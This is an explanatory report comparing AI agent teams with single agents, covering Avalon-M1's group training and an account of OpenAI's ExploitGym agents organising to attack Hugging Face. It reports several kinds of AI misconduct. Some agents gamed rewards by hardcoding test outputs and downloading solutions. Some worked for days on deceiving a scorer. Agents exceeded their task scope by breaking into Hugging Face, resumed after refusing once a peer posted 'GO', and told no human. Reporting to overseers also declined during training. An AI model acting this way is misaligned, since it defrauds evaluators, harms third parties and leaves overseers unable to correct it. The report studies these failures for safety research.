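Two other recent tests gave a single agent and a team equal budgets. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a single Claude Opus 5.5 agent with $300 to spend made a kernel for an AMD chip run 1.65 times as fast, and a team with the same budget made it run 2.13 times as fast. In the second test, on Mac computers, both started from code that was already highly optimised. After each had spent $200, their results were close. The single agent was ahead on the workload it had been optimising, and the team was ahead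 on two others.

Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and reviews of each other's findings. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were elsewhere. Within the core code, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so someone who wanted to find as many as possible would do well to run both.

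### Managers and cheaper workers

Many commercial systems put one agent in charge of the others. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the forum with a manager agent that assigned work and collected reports, while the other agents could not communicate directly. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and agents working alone, at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it.

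Managers can still be useful. The AI company Cohere tested them on ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild 200 programs, using each program's documentation and a copy that the agents can run but not read. @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* (2026) reports that a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 52.1% of the hidden checks on average, while a leader with workers passed 61.8%. When Cohere told the single agent to plan, build and verify in separate phases, its score rose to 57.7%, closing more than half of the gap with the team's original score. With the same instructions, the team reached 63.1%.

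These comparisons were not matched, since teams cost four to seven times as much as one agent. Teams whose leader waited for its workers also took about three and a half times as long as one agent, according to Cohere's *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026). Having the leader keep working in the meantime cut the team's time by about a fifth, which would still leave the team much slower than one agent. Adding agents saves time only if they divide a fixed amount of work, and these teams did far more work than the single agent.

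Cohere cut costs by using workers only for research and planning, then having the leader write and check the program itself. This scored 63.6% and cost $249 for all 200 programs, while a similar team that used workers in every phase scored 63.2% and cost $510. Replacing the planning workers with Luna, a much cheaper model, kept about half of the gain over a single agent for about 14% of the extra cost. @IT gives Cohere's explanation that each planner could run a different part of the original program and bring back facts the leader lacked, while extra programmers brought no new facts and only received smaller pieces of the plan.

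A team's results also depend on the software that connects its agents. *SoL-Pi* (2026) describes a two-hour contest in which agents tried to reduce the number of machine cycles a kernel needed. A single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles for $39. One group reached 1,127 for $60, but another group, running on less efficient software, reached only 1,366 for $82. A test of one team is therefore weak evidence for or against teams in general.

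### Tasks on which teams do worse

Teams do badly on tasks that must happen in strict order, and also when the facts needed for a decision are scattered among their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, while each agent also had private facts that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. With most Claude models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, because members kept their private facts to themselves or gave in to the apparent consensus. Here too a newer model did much better. Mythos 5 groups, the best tested, were right about 85% of the time, though still less often than the single agent.

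Teams can also do worse than their most capable member. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford in which this happened even when the researchers told the teams who that member was. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. For a developer who combines a strong model with several cheap ones, it may be safer to let the strong one decide and use the others to gather information, much as Cohere did.

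Infobae reports that teams of agents did better than single agents on the commercial goal but worse on ethics in all 12 simulated jobs set by researchers from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. Ten of the jobs were in business consulting and two in software. In one, a bank wanted higher profits from new loans. The single agent identified targeting the most profitable customers as predatory lending and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

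The researchers blame the division of labour. An agent that only calculated projected income never considered the plan as a whole. When agents did raise ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with the older Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so it may continue to shrink. For now, a developer who has tested one agent for safety can't assume that a team of the same agents will behave as well. A benchmark that measures only the commercial result would count the bank team's plan as a success.

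### The same result sooner, or a result one agent would never reach

Several of the clearest results suggest that teams mainly save time. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on controlling groups of robot arms through cameras, with a limit of 24 hours per task. A single agent and three kinds of team each finished between 27 and 29 tasks, but within the first six hours the teams had finished 22 or 23 and the single agent only 14. On the tasks with the most robots, the median time was 22 hours for the single agent and 5.5 hours for a team with a hierarchy. The teams used more tokens, because more agents had more to read. One kind of team created helpers only when it could divide the work, which made it somewhat slower than the other two but used over 40% fewer tokens.

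Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, supports the same conclusion. Understanding AI reports that most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and that adding more helped much less. In two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Ord quantifies this trade-off between time and agent-hours with a parallelisation exponent, λ, which he estimates at 0.5 to 0.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A λ of 0.6, for example, means that ten agents finish a task about four times as fast as one. Ord describes his range as "very much in line with estimates from economists" for human teams. If the range also held for Opus 5.5, ten agents would need between six and ten hours to do what 100 do in two, but they would use 63 to 100 agent-hours instead of 200.

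Understanding AI also describes a paper released on 17 September 2026 by scientists from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley that supports the opposite view. They found that teams scored higher than single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. A team also finished one task that the single agent could not. The teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way.

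The paper appears to be *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, by Park and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, identical agents recorded verified progress in a shared log, and the researchers compared a team of up to five with the best of the same number of agents working separately. That is a stricter baseline than one agent working alone, because the team has no advantage in numbers. But the results cover only a few tasks, and we can infer very little from them about groups of hundreds.

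Wang and colleagues have some evidence of their own for this view. One of their tasks was to translate part of the proof of Carleson's theorem, a result about representing functions as sums of waves, into a form that a computer can check. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams scored 54.8. More time would probably not have closed this gap. On the network task, the only one where they varied session length, giving an agent 12 hours instead of 6 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7. Spending those 12 agent-hours on two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points.

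Small teams of a weak model could sometimes replace a stronger model. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, teams of Qwen agents did better on four of the eight tasks where the researchers could compare them. On the Carleson task, the Qwen teams scored 52.0 and the Sol agents scored 47.9. Someone with access only to the weaker model could therefore reach results that had seemed to need the stronger one. This doesn't show that the teams could do something no single agent could, since a stronger model working alone came close.

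Much of the disagreement is about why a lone agent stops improving. *Stateless Language Agents* cites a comparison of programming sessions of up to 100 million tokens, in which agents at first improved faster than repeated fresh attempts would have, but eventually fell behind. In another system, an agent that had decided to stop was restarted in the same conversation, and it mostly used the extra computation to reach the same decision. These problems come from continuing one long conversation, and a developer could fix some of them without a team. A lone agent could regularly start with an empty context window and read its own notes, which would give it some of what teammates provide, though more slowly. To show that a task needs a team, researchers would have to show that the team outperforms this kind of agent as well.

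Teams also seem to be more consistent. In one experiment in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team reached the target in all 20 runs and a single agent in 16, and the two took about the same time in a typical run. With so few runs, the difference in success could be chance. But Wang and colleagues found that team scores varied less than single-agent scores on 8 of their 12 tasks. A single agent that succeeds four times out of five can do the task, but someone who can make only one attempt has a good reason to pay for the team.

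The evidence that teams work faster is stronger than the evidence that they can do things no single agent could, which is growing but comes from a few long tasks with automatic scoring. For a developer with a deadline, the distinction may hardly matter. In *RoboTeam*, a single agent finished 14 tasks in six hours, while a team finished 22 or 23. The single agent could have finished most of the rest by the next day, but that would be too late for someone who had only six hours. Time savings also accumulate when each result is the starting point for the next, as in AI research. A team that needs 5.5 hours for a step can complete four steps in the 22 hours that a single agent spends on the first. If nobody is waiting for the answer, a single agent will often reach it too, using fewer tokens.

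## Training models to work as a group: Kimi K2.5 and Avalon-M1

Some of the teams in these tests may have done badly because their members had learned to work alone. Developers train most recent models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The earlier reasoning models that Noam Brown of OpenAI described were trained alone, so they were never rewarded for reading another model's messages.

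Brown had wanted to change this for some time. In a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he compared the AIs of the time to cavemen, who had the same anatomy as people today but built no semiconductors or nuclear reactors. He attributes the difference to thousands of years of cooperation and competition, and thinks billions of AIs could build a civilisation in a similar way. The comparison shows his ambition, but it is weak evidence about agents that exchange messages for a few hours.

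He also complained that most work on groups of agents relied on hand-made rules instead of general methods that improve with more computation. OpenAI had relied on such rules too. Understanding AI points out that a slide from its 2025 developer conference showed agents in a strict hierarchy, whereas OpenAI's newer agents create their own structure for each task. Brown attributes this change mainly to more general and powerful models, and has said little about how OpenAI trained them.

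Self-play, which the program AlphaZero used to learn chess and Go, doesn't carry over to training a group to cooperate. Brown told Latent Space that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Outside such games, he said, that defensive strategy is no longer useful, and he expects self-play on something like mathematics to produce very strange behaviour. A group that works together on a proof or a program therefore needs a reward that comes from the task, and the developer has to decide which members receive it.

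### Which agent earned the reward

Suppose nine agents spend five hours on a program that passes 80% of its tests. One agent wrote most of the code, another found a serious bug, and a third spent the whole time on an approach that failed. The single test score doesn't show which agents deserve credit for it, a difficulty researchers call the *credit-assignment problem*. If training rewards all nine equally, it also strengthens the behaviour of the agent that contributed nothing.

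*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI avoids the problem in its model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and freezes the subagents, so training never changes them. Its stated reasons are that it is unclear which agent deserves the credit and that training all the agents together is unstable. The orchestrator can learn which tasks to divide and what to ask for, but the subagents never get better at working in a group. Moonshot has used the system with up to 100 subagents in K2.5 and 300 in its successor, K2.6.

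Other researchers try to estimate what each member contributed, for instance by asking how the task would have turned out without it. *From Delegation to Coordination* takes this approach, making each subagent's credit depend on its report. These estimates can be wrong, and they add work to training that is already expensive.

Zarov and his colleagues at the company General Reasoning tried the simplest alternative, training every member and giving them all the same credit. They had some reason to think this could work, because in experiments with the computer game StarCraft, agents trained only on their team's reward had matched agents trained with methods built to assign credit.

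### How Avalon-M1 works

The researchers built Avalon-M1-Mini from an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The Nvidia model is much smaller and less capable than the best current models. They first fine-tuned it on 38,374 examples collected from the model GLM-5.2, then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 sets of tasks, including mathematical proofs, rebuilding software and simulated betting.

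Every member of a group runs on the same weights. One agent, called the CEO, reads the task, writes a plan and hires up to eight specialists. It gives each one a role (such as "Data Engineer"), a job description and a set of tools, and it can later fire specialists or hire new ones.

The agents share a set of files and a message board similar to Slack. For each channel, an agent can choose to receive full posts, receive short previews, or mute the channel. Messages are delivered only after the recipient finishes its current turn, so they never interrupt an agent while it is reasoning. Any agent can also read everything another agent has read or written.

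The reward for an attempt is the total that all members earned:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \sum_{t} r_{k,t},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward agent $k$ received at point $t$. Training compares 16 attempts at the same task. If the average score is 50 and one group scores 60, everything that any member of that group wrote becomes slightly more likely in similar situations. If another group scores 40, everything its members wrote becomes slightly less likely, including any good work. A lazy member of a successful group gets undeserved credit, but over thousands of attempts useful habits should turn up more often in the groups that score well.

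This makes learning noisy. The attempts are long, each has several agents, and each kind of task gets only a small share of the training. Zarov and colleagues needed large batches of attempts to get a usable signal, and they don't know whether the method would work for hundreds of agents. Kimi's subagents are frozen, which avoids this difficulty and may be why Moonshot could use so many.

The shared reward alone gives a group no reason to work in parallel, because a slow solution earns as much as a fast one. The researchers therefore set a deadline, which began at two hours and rose to just over five by the end of training. They favoured tasks where partial progress counts, such as the share of tests a program passes, and gave each group the reward it had earned by the deadline, with no bonus for finishing early. Between 35% and 50% of attempts usually ran until the deadline.

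Each attempt had a hiring limit, and the researchers penalised groups that hired fewer agents than it allowed. A rise in hiring would therefore not show that the model had learned that extra agents were useful.

### A faster group, but only slightly better answers

After training, working as a group raised scores substantially on some tasks. On a benchmark of difficult olympiad proofs, Avalon-M1-Mini scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% with eight specialists. Across 16 benchmarks scored in percent, the group did better on 12, and its average gain over all 16 was 3.6 points. If groups made no difference, a result this consistent would arise by chance about 3% of the time, although three of the 16 benchmarks are different years of the same mathematics competition. More than half of the total gain came from the olympiad proofs and JobBench, a test of professional work on which the score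 rose from 21.4% to 37.0%.

Adding specialists did not always improve results. The proof score was higher with two specialists (43.7%) or four (45.2%) than with eight. In a simulated betting season, the single agent lost about 4% of its money, while the group of eight lost about 23%.

The full group also brought no real benefit on coding. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, the score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. On a set of 51 difficult software repairs, the single agent solved 14, a group with two specialists solved 18 and a group with eight solved 12. The two-specialist result is encouraging, but four extra repairs could easily be luck. Software was the largest category of training environments, so a lack of practice probably doesn't explain the poor results. Coding tasks often have many interdependent parts, and Anthropic's researchers have also reported that most coding tasks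 suit groups badly.

Zarov and colleagues then ran a matched comparison on 14 of the benchmarks. They refused to accept a single agent's answer until the agent had written as many tokens as the group of eight specialists. This recovered about four fifths of the group's gain on the tasks where the group had done better, so most of that gain came from using more computation. On the proofs, the single agent scored 38.8%, almost exactly the same as the group. The group kept a lead of about 7 points on searching for obscure facts and 4 points on JobBench.

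The researchers also ran eight agents separately and had another copy of the model pick the best answer. On average, the group beat this method by less than a point. The group scored almost 12 points higher on JobBench, where a task has parts to combine, but almost 8 points lower on the search benchmark, where one lucky attempt is enough if the model picks it.

The group's clearest advantage was *latency*, the time from the start of a task to its result. Actual times depend on how busy the computers are, so the researchers estimated latency from the longest chain of steps that each depended on the last. They assumed that each agent writes 50 tokens a second and added the time its tools took. On 12 benchmarks, the group reached similar scores in about a third of the time the longer-thinking agent needed. A proof took the group 48 minutes on average, compared with 132 for that agent. The separate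 agents took about 1.8 times as long as the group, because the selector had to wait for the slowest of them and then read all eight attempts.

A threefold speed-up from nine agents corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, since $9^{0.5} = 3$. That is at the bottom of the range Ord estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. The nine agents used no more tokens than the longer-thinking agent, because they write nothing while they wait for one another. A user would still need enough computing capacity to run several agents at once.

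On open-ended research and engineering tasks that ran for up to 12 hours, the single agent started faster while the groups were still hiring and planning. Groups with two or four specialists overtook it after about 24 minutes. Their final scores were 0.192 and 0.198 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.185 for the single agent and 0.181 for the group of eight. The differences are small, but the pattern resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that a larger team can do worse than a smaller one.

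### Did training for groups make the difference?

Two models without this training performed worse when the researchers placed them in the same kind of organisation. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average fell by 2.7 points. Inkling Small also did worse on 12, with an average loss of 5.2 points. Zarov and colleagues caution that these models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation in general.

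A larger gap in the evidence is that the researchers lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks with the same budget. Avalon-M1-Mini beat Nemotron on 17 of 18 benchmarks even when both worked alone, so training evidently improved more than just its teamwork. About 90% of the training tokens came from group attempts. A model trained only to work alone might have been a stronger single agent, and the group's advantage over it might have been smaller or absent.

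The results show that a developer can train all the members on one shared reward without working out what each one contributed, at least for groups of up to nine. Nobody has compared this method with Kimi's on the same model and tasks, so we don't know whether it is better.

### Lead engineers and reviewers

The groups organised themselves differently as training went on. At first, all the specialists usually reported to the CEO. Later, the CEO often hired a "Lead Engineer", and in software-building tasks these leads rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's work 15 times as often as another colleague's.

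Economists who model firms as communication networks had predicted a central member like this, but expected it to be mainly a manager who summarises other people's work. Avalon's leads mostly built things. They used production tools twice as often as other specialists and used only 6.5% of their tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Zarov and colleagues compare this to a surgical team, in which one person operates and the others assist. Plans that split a program into parts for different agents fell from 71% to 36% of all plans, while plans in which one agent built and others tested and reviewed rose from 22% to 49%.

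Agents also checked each other's work more. The share of groups with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. In one proof, an agent claimed that however you colour the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours, two different numbers and their sum will share a colour. A reviewer refuted this by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The group submitted another member's proof instead and got full marks. In a betting task, an analyst found that a colleague's model made money only on data it had already seen, and the CEO stopped the betting.

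Some reviews were wrong. On a chemistry task, a reviewer changed a correct ring of four carbon atoms to one of three, and the original author had to change it back. The researchers counted reviews but did not measure how often the reviews were right, which matters because the reviewers were copies of the agents they reviewed.

Coordination took up about 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. It grew much more slowly than it would if every member had to talk to every other. Lines of code grew more slowly than the number of specialists, $N$, at a rate of roughly $N^{0.41}$, so doubling the specialists produced about a third more code. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. Lines of code are a crude measure of useful work, and Zarov and colleagues note that leaving the CEO out of $N$ may make the exponents look lower than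 they are.

It is hard to tell how much of this organisation originated in training, because the researchers had already put a CEO in charge and the base model had learned from human writing, which includes a lot about companies. The researchers acknowledge both influences. But the same shifts towards leads and central builders appeared on tasks the model had not trained on, so they weren't only a response to particular training tasks.

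### Shortcuts in the training tasks

A system that learns from rewards can learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During the run, General Reasoning made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks to address both cheating and ordinary faults. One group asked to write a database server in the programming language Rust submitted a Rust program that only launched a server written in Python. Another agent, asked to write a compiler, stored the correct outputs for known test programs in a table. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

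When the researchers closed one loophole, agents often found another way to cheat. In one set of programming tasks, agents could find the real solution in the code's stored history. After the researchers removed it, one audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

These results don't show that groups cheat more than single agents, since the researchers did not compare them. But a shared reward could make cheating worse. If one agent finds a shortcut, training reinforces the behaviour of the whole group, including any agent that detected the shortcut and didn't report it.

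### Agents that refuse and tell nobody

Zarov and colleagues tested how the model treated human oversight at ten points in its training, from step 50 to step 200. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each point. None of these rewarded the agents for obedience or reporting during training, so the scenarios tested how habits from ordinary tasks carried over.

One scenario gave eight agents a way to take control from a human committee. Between 88% and 98% of agents considered this in their reasoning, but none of the 2,400 did it. At step 50, at least one agent in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, and in 20% of runs agents petitioned the committee. From step 100 on, at most 7% of runs included either kind of report.

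In the next scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a product that could catch fire. At least 99% refused to sign at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% at step 50 to 36–38% at steps 165 to 170, returned to 68% at step 190, and fell to 53% at step 200. The change over the whole period was not statistically significant.

The researchers based the last scenario on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They planted agents that urged the group to join a cyberattack in order to get credit for an impossible task. No one in the group joined, but the share of runs in which an agent warned the team in charge of the evaluation fell from 77% at step 50 to 20% at step 100, and to between 0% and 3% from step 150. It was zero in the last three tests. In those tests the planted agents ran on a different version of the model, so the pressure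 was not quite the same, but reporting had already dropped sharply by then.

Until step 180, agents in nearly every run of the cyberattack scenario at least considered warning the evaluation team. By step 200, the share of runs in which they did had fallen to 70%. So for most of training, the agents recognised the problem and thought about telling someone, but they actually told someone less and less often.

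Zarov and colleagues call this "organisational insularity". They hypothesise that training never rewarded the agents for contacting anyone outside the group, so the agents learned to concentrate on their own organisation. The deadline may have added to this, since a report takes time and brings no reward. The researchers say their experiments do not isolate the cause. Other studies have found that single agents also report wrongdoing less when their task is more complex or when they have other options, so the decline may not be specific to groups. The hypothesis also does not easily explain the recovery in the safety-report scenario, because the reward for reporting was still zero when reporting rose again.

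The researchers also ran five games about cooperation, and some of the results fit their explanation better. In one, each agent could contribute to a common pot. When agents could punish those who gave little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training. Without punishment, they rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to about 50%. In another game, agents could choose a small guaranteed payoff or a larger one that required at least six of the eight agents to choose it. The share who chose the larger payoff fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' reasoning did not become more selfish, but they mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often.

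Other games usually went better. Agents that shared a fishery never exhausted it. Groups that could spend resources on harming a rival spent 56% of them that way at step 50, but 10% to 12% late in training. In a crew of eight with too little air, enough members left to save the rest in every run until step 200. At step 200, in two of 30 runs, most of those chosen by lot refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard. Cooperation seemed to hold up where a rule enforced it or it benefited the agents within the game, and to weaken where it depended on trust. Reporting to an outsider presumably brought them no immediate benefit.

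A supervisor loses a lot when agents stay silent, even if they refuse every harmful request. If one faulty or malicious agent goes ahead with an attack, the others won't stop it just by declining to join. One possible advantage of a group is that its members can watch each other, so that any of eight agents could raise the alarm. In the takeover and cyberattack scenarios, training removed most of that advantage.

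A useful follow-up would train a single agent and a group on the same tasks, and give another group a reward for justified reports. That could separate the effect of the shared reward from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Zarov and colleagues say they plan to test rewards for reporting, but rewarding every report might teach agents to send false alarms, so the reward would have to depend on whether the report was correct.

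### Whether to publish the recipe

General Reasoning has described its method openly and plans to release the model's weights, the software that connects the agents and the training tasks. Zarov and colleagues argue that this lets outsiders examine the work, and that more researchers outside the leading companies should study collectives. They describe the model as below the frontier in overall ability, but large enough for researchers to find out something about how collective behaviour is learned. They judge the release a net benefit but say they may change their minds if new safety results give them reason to.

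Their own results support part of this argument. Because OpenAI has given few details of its multi-agent training, outsiders can't repeat it to see whether reporting declines. With Avalon's weights and tasks, they could check the result, try other rewards and look for the point at which reporting starts to decline.

Zarov and colleagues concede that openness also makes it easier for others to build more capable collectives, including for coordinated misuse. A small model is not automatically safe, because adding members to the group can improve results without making the model larger. They also worry that more capable groups may have an incentive to seize computing resources if they perform better as they grow, and that training on very long tasks could produce groups that are hard to shut down.

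For now, the recipe seems likely to mainly help someone misusing it to work faster, since one agent with the same number of tokens recovered most of the gain. The case for publication would be weaker if groups could do things that no single agent could. But the leading companies use several orders of magnitude more computing power for reinforcement learning, and the researchers expect that more training could bring out more advanced collective behaviour. General Reasoning can't take back weights once they are public, so its right to reconsider applies only to later releases. It could reduce the risk by withholding stronger weights in future while still publishing the method and the safety results, though outsiders would then need their own computing power to check them.

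## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

Zarov and colleagues based their cyberattack scenario on a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of them found ways to communicate with one another and reach systems outside OpenAI, and several hundred attacked Hugging Face. Developers built the groups behind Kimi, Avalon and the Navier–Stokes proof on purpose, but nobody chose to form this one, so it gives some idea of whether agents cooperate only when developers intend them to.

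*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs most of what the agents did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. By their count, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

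Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages on the board. Over the whole period, each agent sent an average of about 58 messages and files, compared with about 270 messages per agent in the Navier–Stokes run. However, many of the ExploitGym agents were active for only part of the time.

### A cheat that was already good enough

In each ExploitGym task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

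Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how each agent had obtained its flag, so they spent most of the following days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

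The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.

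The agents' mistake about the scorer resembles the shared blind spot that makes voting among copies unreliable. The mistake was reasonable, since the published test does include the check. But the agent that started the board passed the belief on to its successor as a fact, and the group then organised days of work around it. An agent could test the belief only by submitting its answer, which ended its run. Adding hundreds of agents gave the group far more labour without correcting the assumption.

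### Owners, vetoes and countdowns

The agent that started the board wanted help with a task it considered impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent became something like an orchestrator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Other agents, however, were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, and they divided the attackers into "lanes".

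Unlike Avalon's groups, which started with a CEO, OpenAI's agents had no appointed leader, but several of them became leaders. They had some preparation for this, because OpenAI trains its models to delegate.

The agents also adopted HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, GO to authorise one, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a particular file or project. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

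These conventions often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as consent. OpenAI quotes another complaining that colleagues had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work. Agents could also post under each other's names. After one did so by accident, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had done so by the end of 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

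A veto once restrained the group. An agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access, and asked the others for "consent or veto". Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. Both agents remained active in the group, which was breaking into a company's servers.

### What one agent finds, all can use

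Agents with impossible tasks had a strong reason to use the board. They faced the same obstacle, and a general way to deceive the scorer would have helped all of them. One agent's success also did not prevent another from succeeding.

A small calculation shows how much sharing can be worth. Suppose 700 agents each have a 0.5% chance of finding a trick that works for everyone. An agent that works alone has a 0.5% chance of benefiting. If all of them share what they find, every agent benefits as long as at least one succeeds, and the chance of that is

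$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{700} \approx 0.97.$$

The true figure for copies of one model would be lower, because they tend to look in the same places. But the gain is so large that a group would still benefit greatly even if much of its effort were duplicated. Something similar happened on 11 July, when one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, another confirmed it on the board, and hundreds abandoned other projects to join in.

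This better explains why an agent would read the board than why it would write on it. A purely self-interested agent would use everyone else's discoveries and spend no effort reporting its own. Wijk and colleagues saw little of this behaviour. Agents often shared tools and findings that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and about a fifth of the 100 agents that the investigators classified gave helping their peers or the group as one reason for joining the attack.

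The board also let work continue after the agent that began it had stopped. The investigators judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Nobody has run a matched comparison, but part of the claim is plausible anyway, because some of the group's experiments risked ending the run of the agent that tried them. A lone agent can't learn from an experiment that ends its run, however many tokens it has, but other agents in a group can learn by watching. A developer could give a lone agent the same advantage by restarting it with a record of what had happened. The benchmark comparisons of single agents and teams did not measure this kind of gain.

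The agents gained very little from this effort. Investigators never saw the group complete its plans for fooling the scorer during the period they studied. Many runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the group ended them, and the attack faded. OpenAI says the agents' work did not improve their scores.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

The investigators call the dangerous tests "self-risking experiments". Coordinators appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer announced a test that might crash its run and promised to report back, but it never did. The others soon warned everyone not to repeat the test. In another case, the agent giving permission told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for permanent death.

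Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. They had already seen their flag by cheating, and they believed the scorer would notice and fail them whatever they did next. The agents called this being "poisoned". One poisoned agent, which still had a very large budget, resisted at first but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after a recruiter told it the information would save hundreds of others.

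Agents sometimes put their own tasks ahead of the group. One agent was the first to propose a certain kind of experiment on the scorer, and had prepared to run it on itself. Minutes before submitting its answer, it decided the risk to its own task was too high and deleted what it had set up.

An agent loses little by giving up a run that has already failed, but one that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do even that, so something else must have been involved. It could have been a general inclination to help, which the investigators emphasise, or obedience, since one volunteer reasoned that it should "obey collective". The difference matters to anyone supervising agents, because an outsider with access to the board could direct obedient agents by posting instructions but would have to give helpful ones a reason.

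### "Task impossible, peers doing it"

The agents generally knew they were outside the limits of their task. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope or that attacking it might be unethical. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

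Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised another agent's activity as malicious and refused to have any part in it. A second agent would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but kept using access it had no right to. OpenAI says that "some agents" walked away and quotes reasoning such as "clearly unethical. We won't." Neither source gives a count, but participation was above 90%, so such refusals were evidently uncommon.

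Messages from other agents could also overcome a refusal. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it.

No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts, the records of each agent's reasoning and actions, and found between three and six cases of an agent considering it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. Avalon's agents also mostly kept quiet late in training, but they refused to join the attack in their test. The test may have been too mild to reproduce what happened at OpenAI, where agents had spent days on tasks they couldn't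 solve and hundreds of their peers had already joined. The models also differ, so the comparison is loose.

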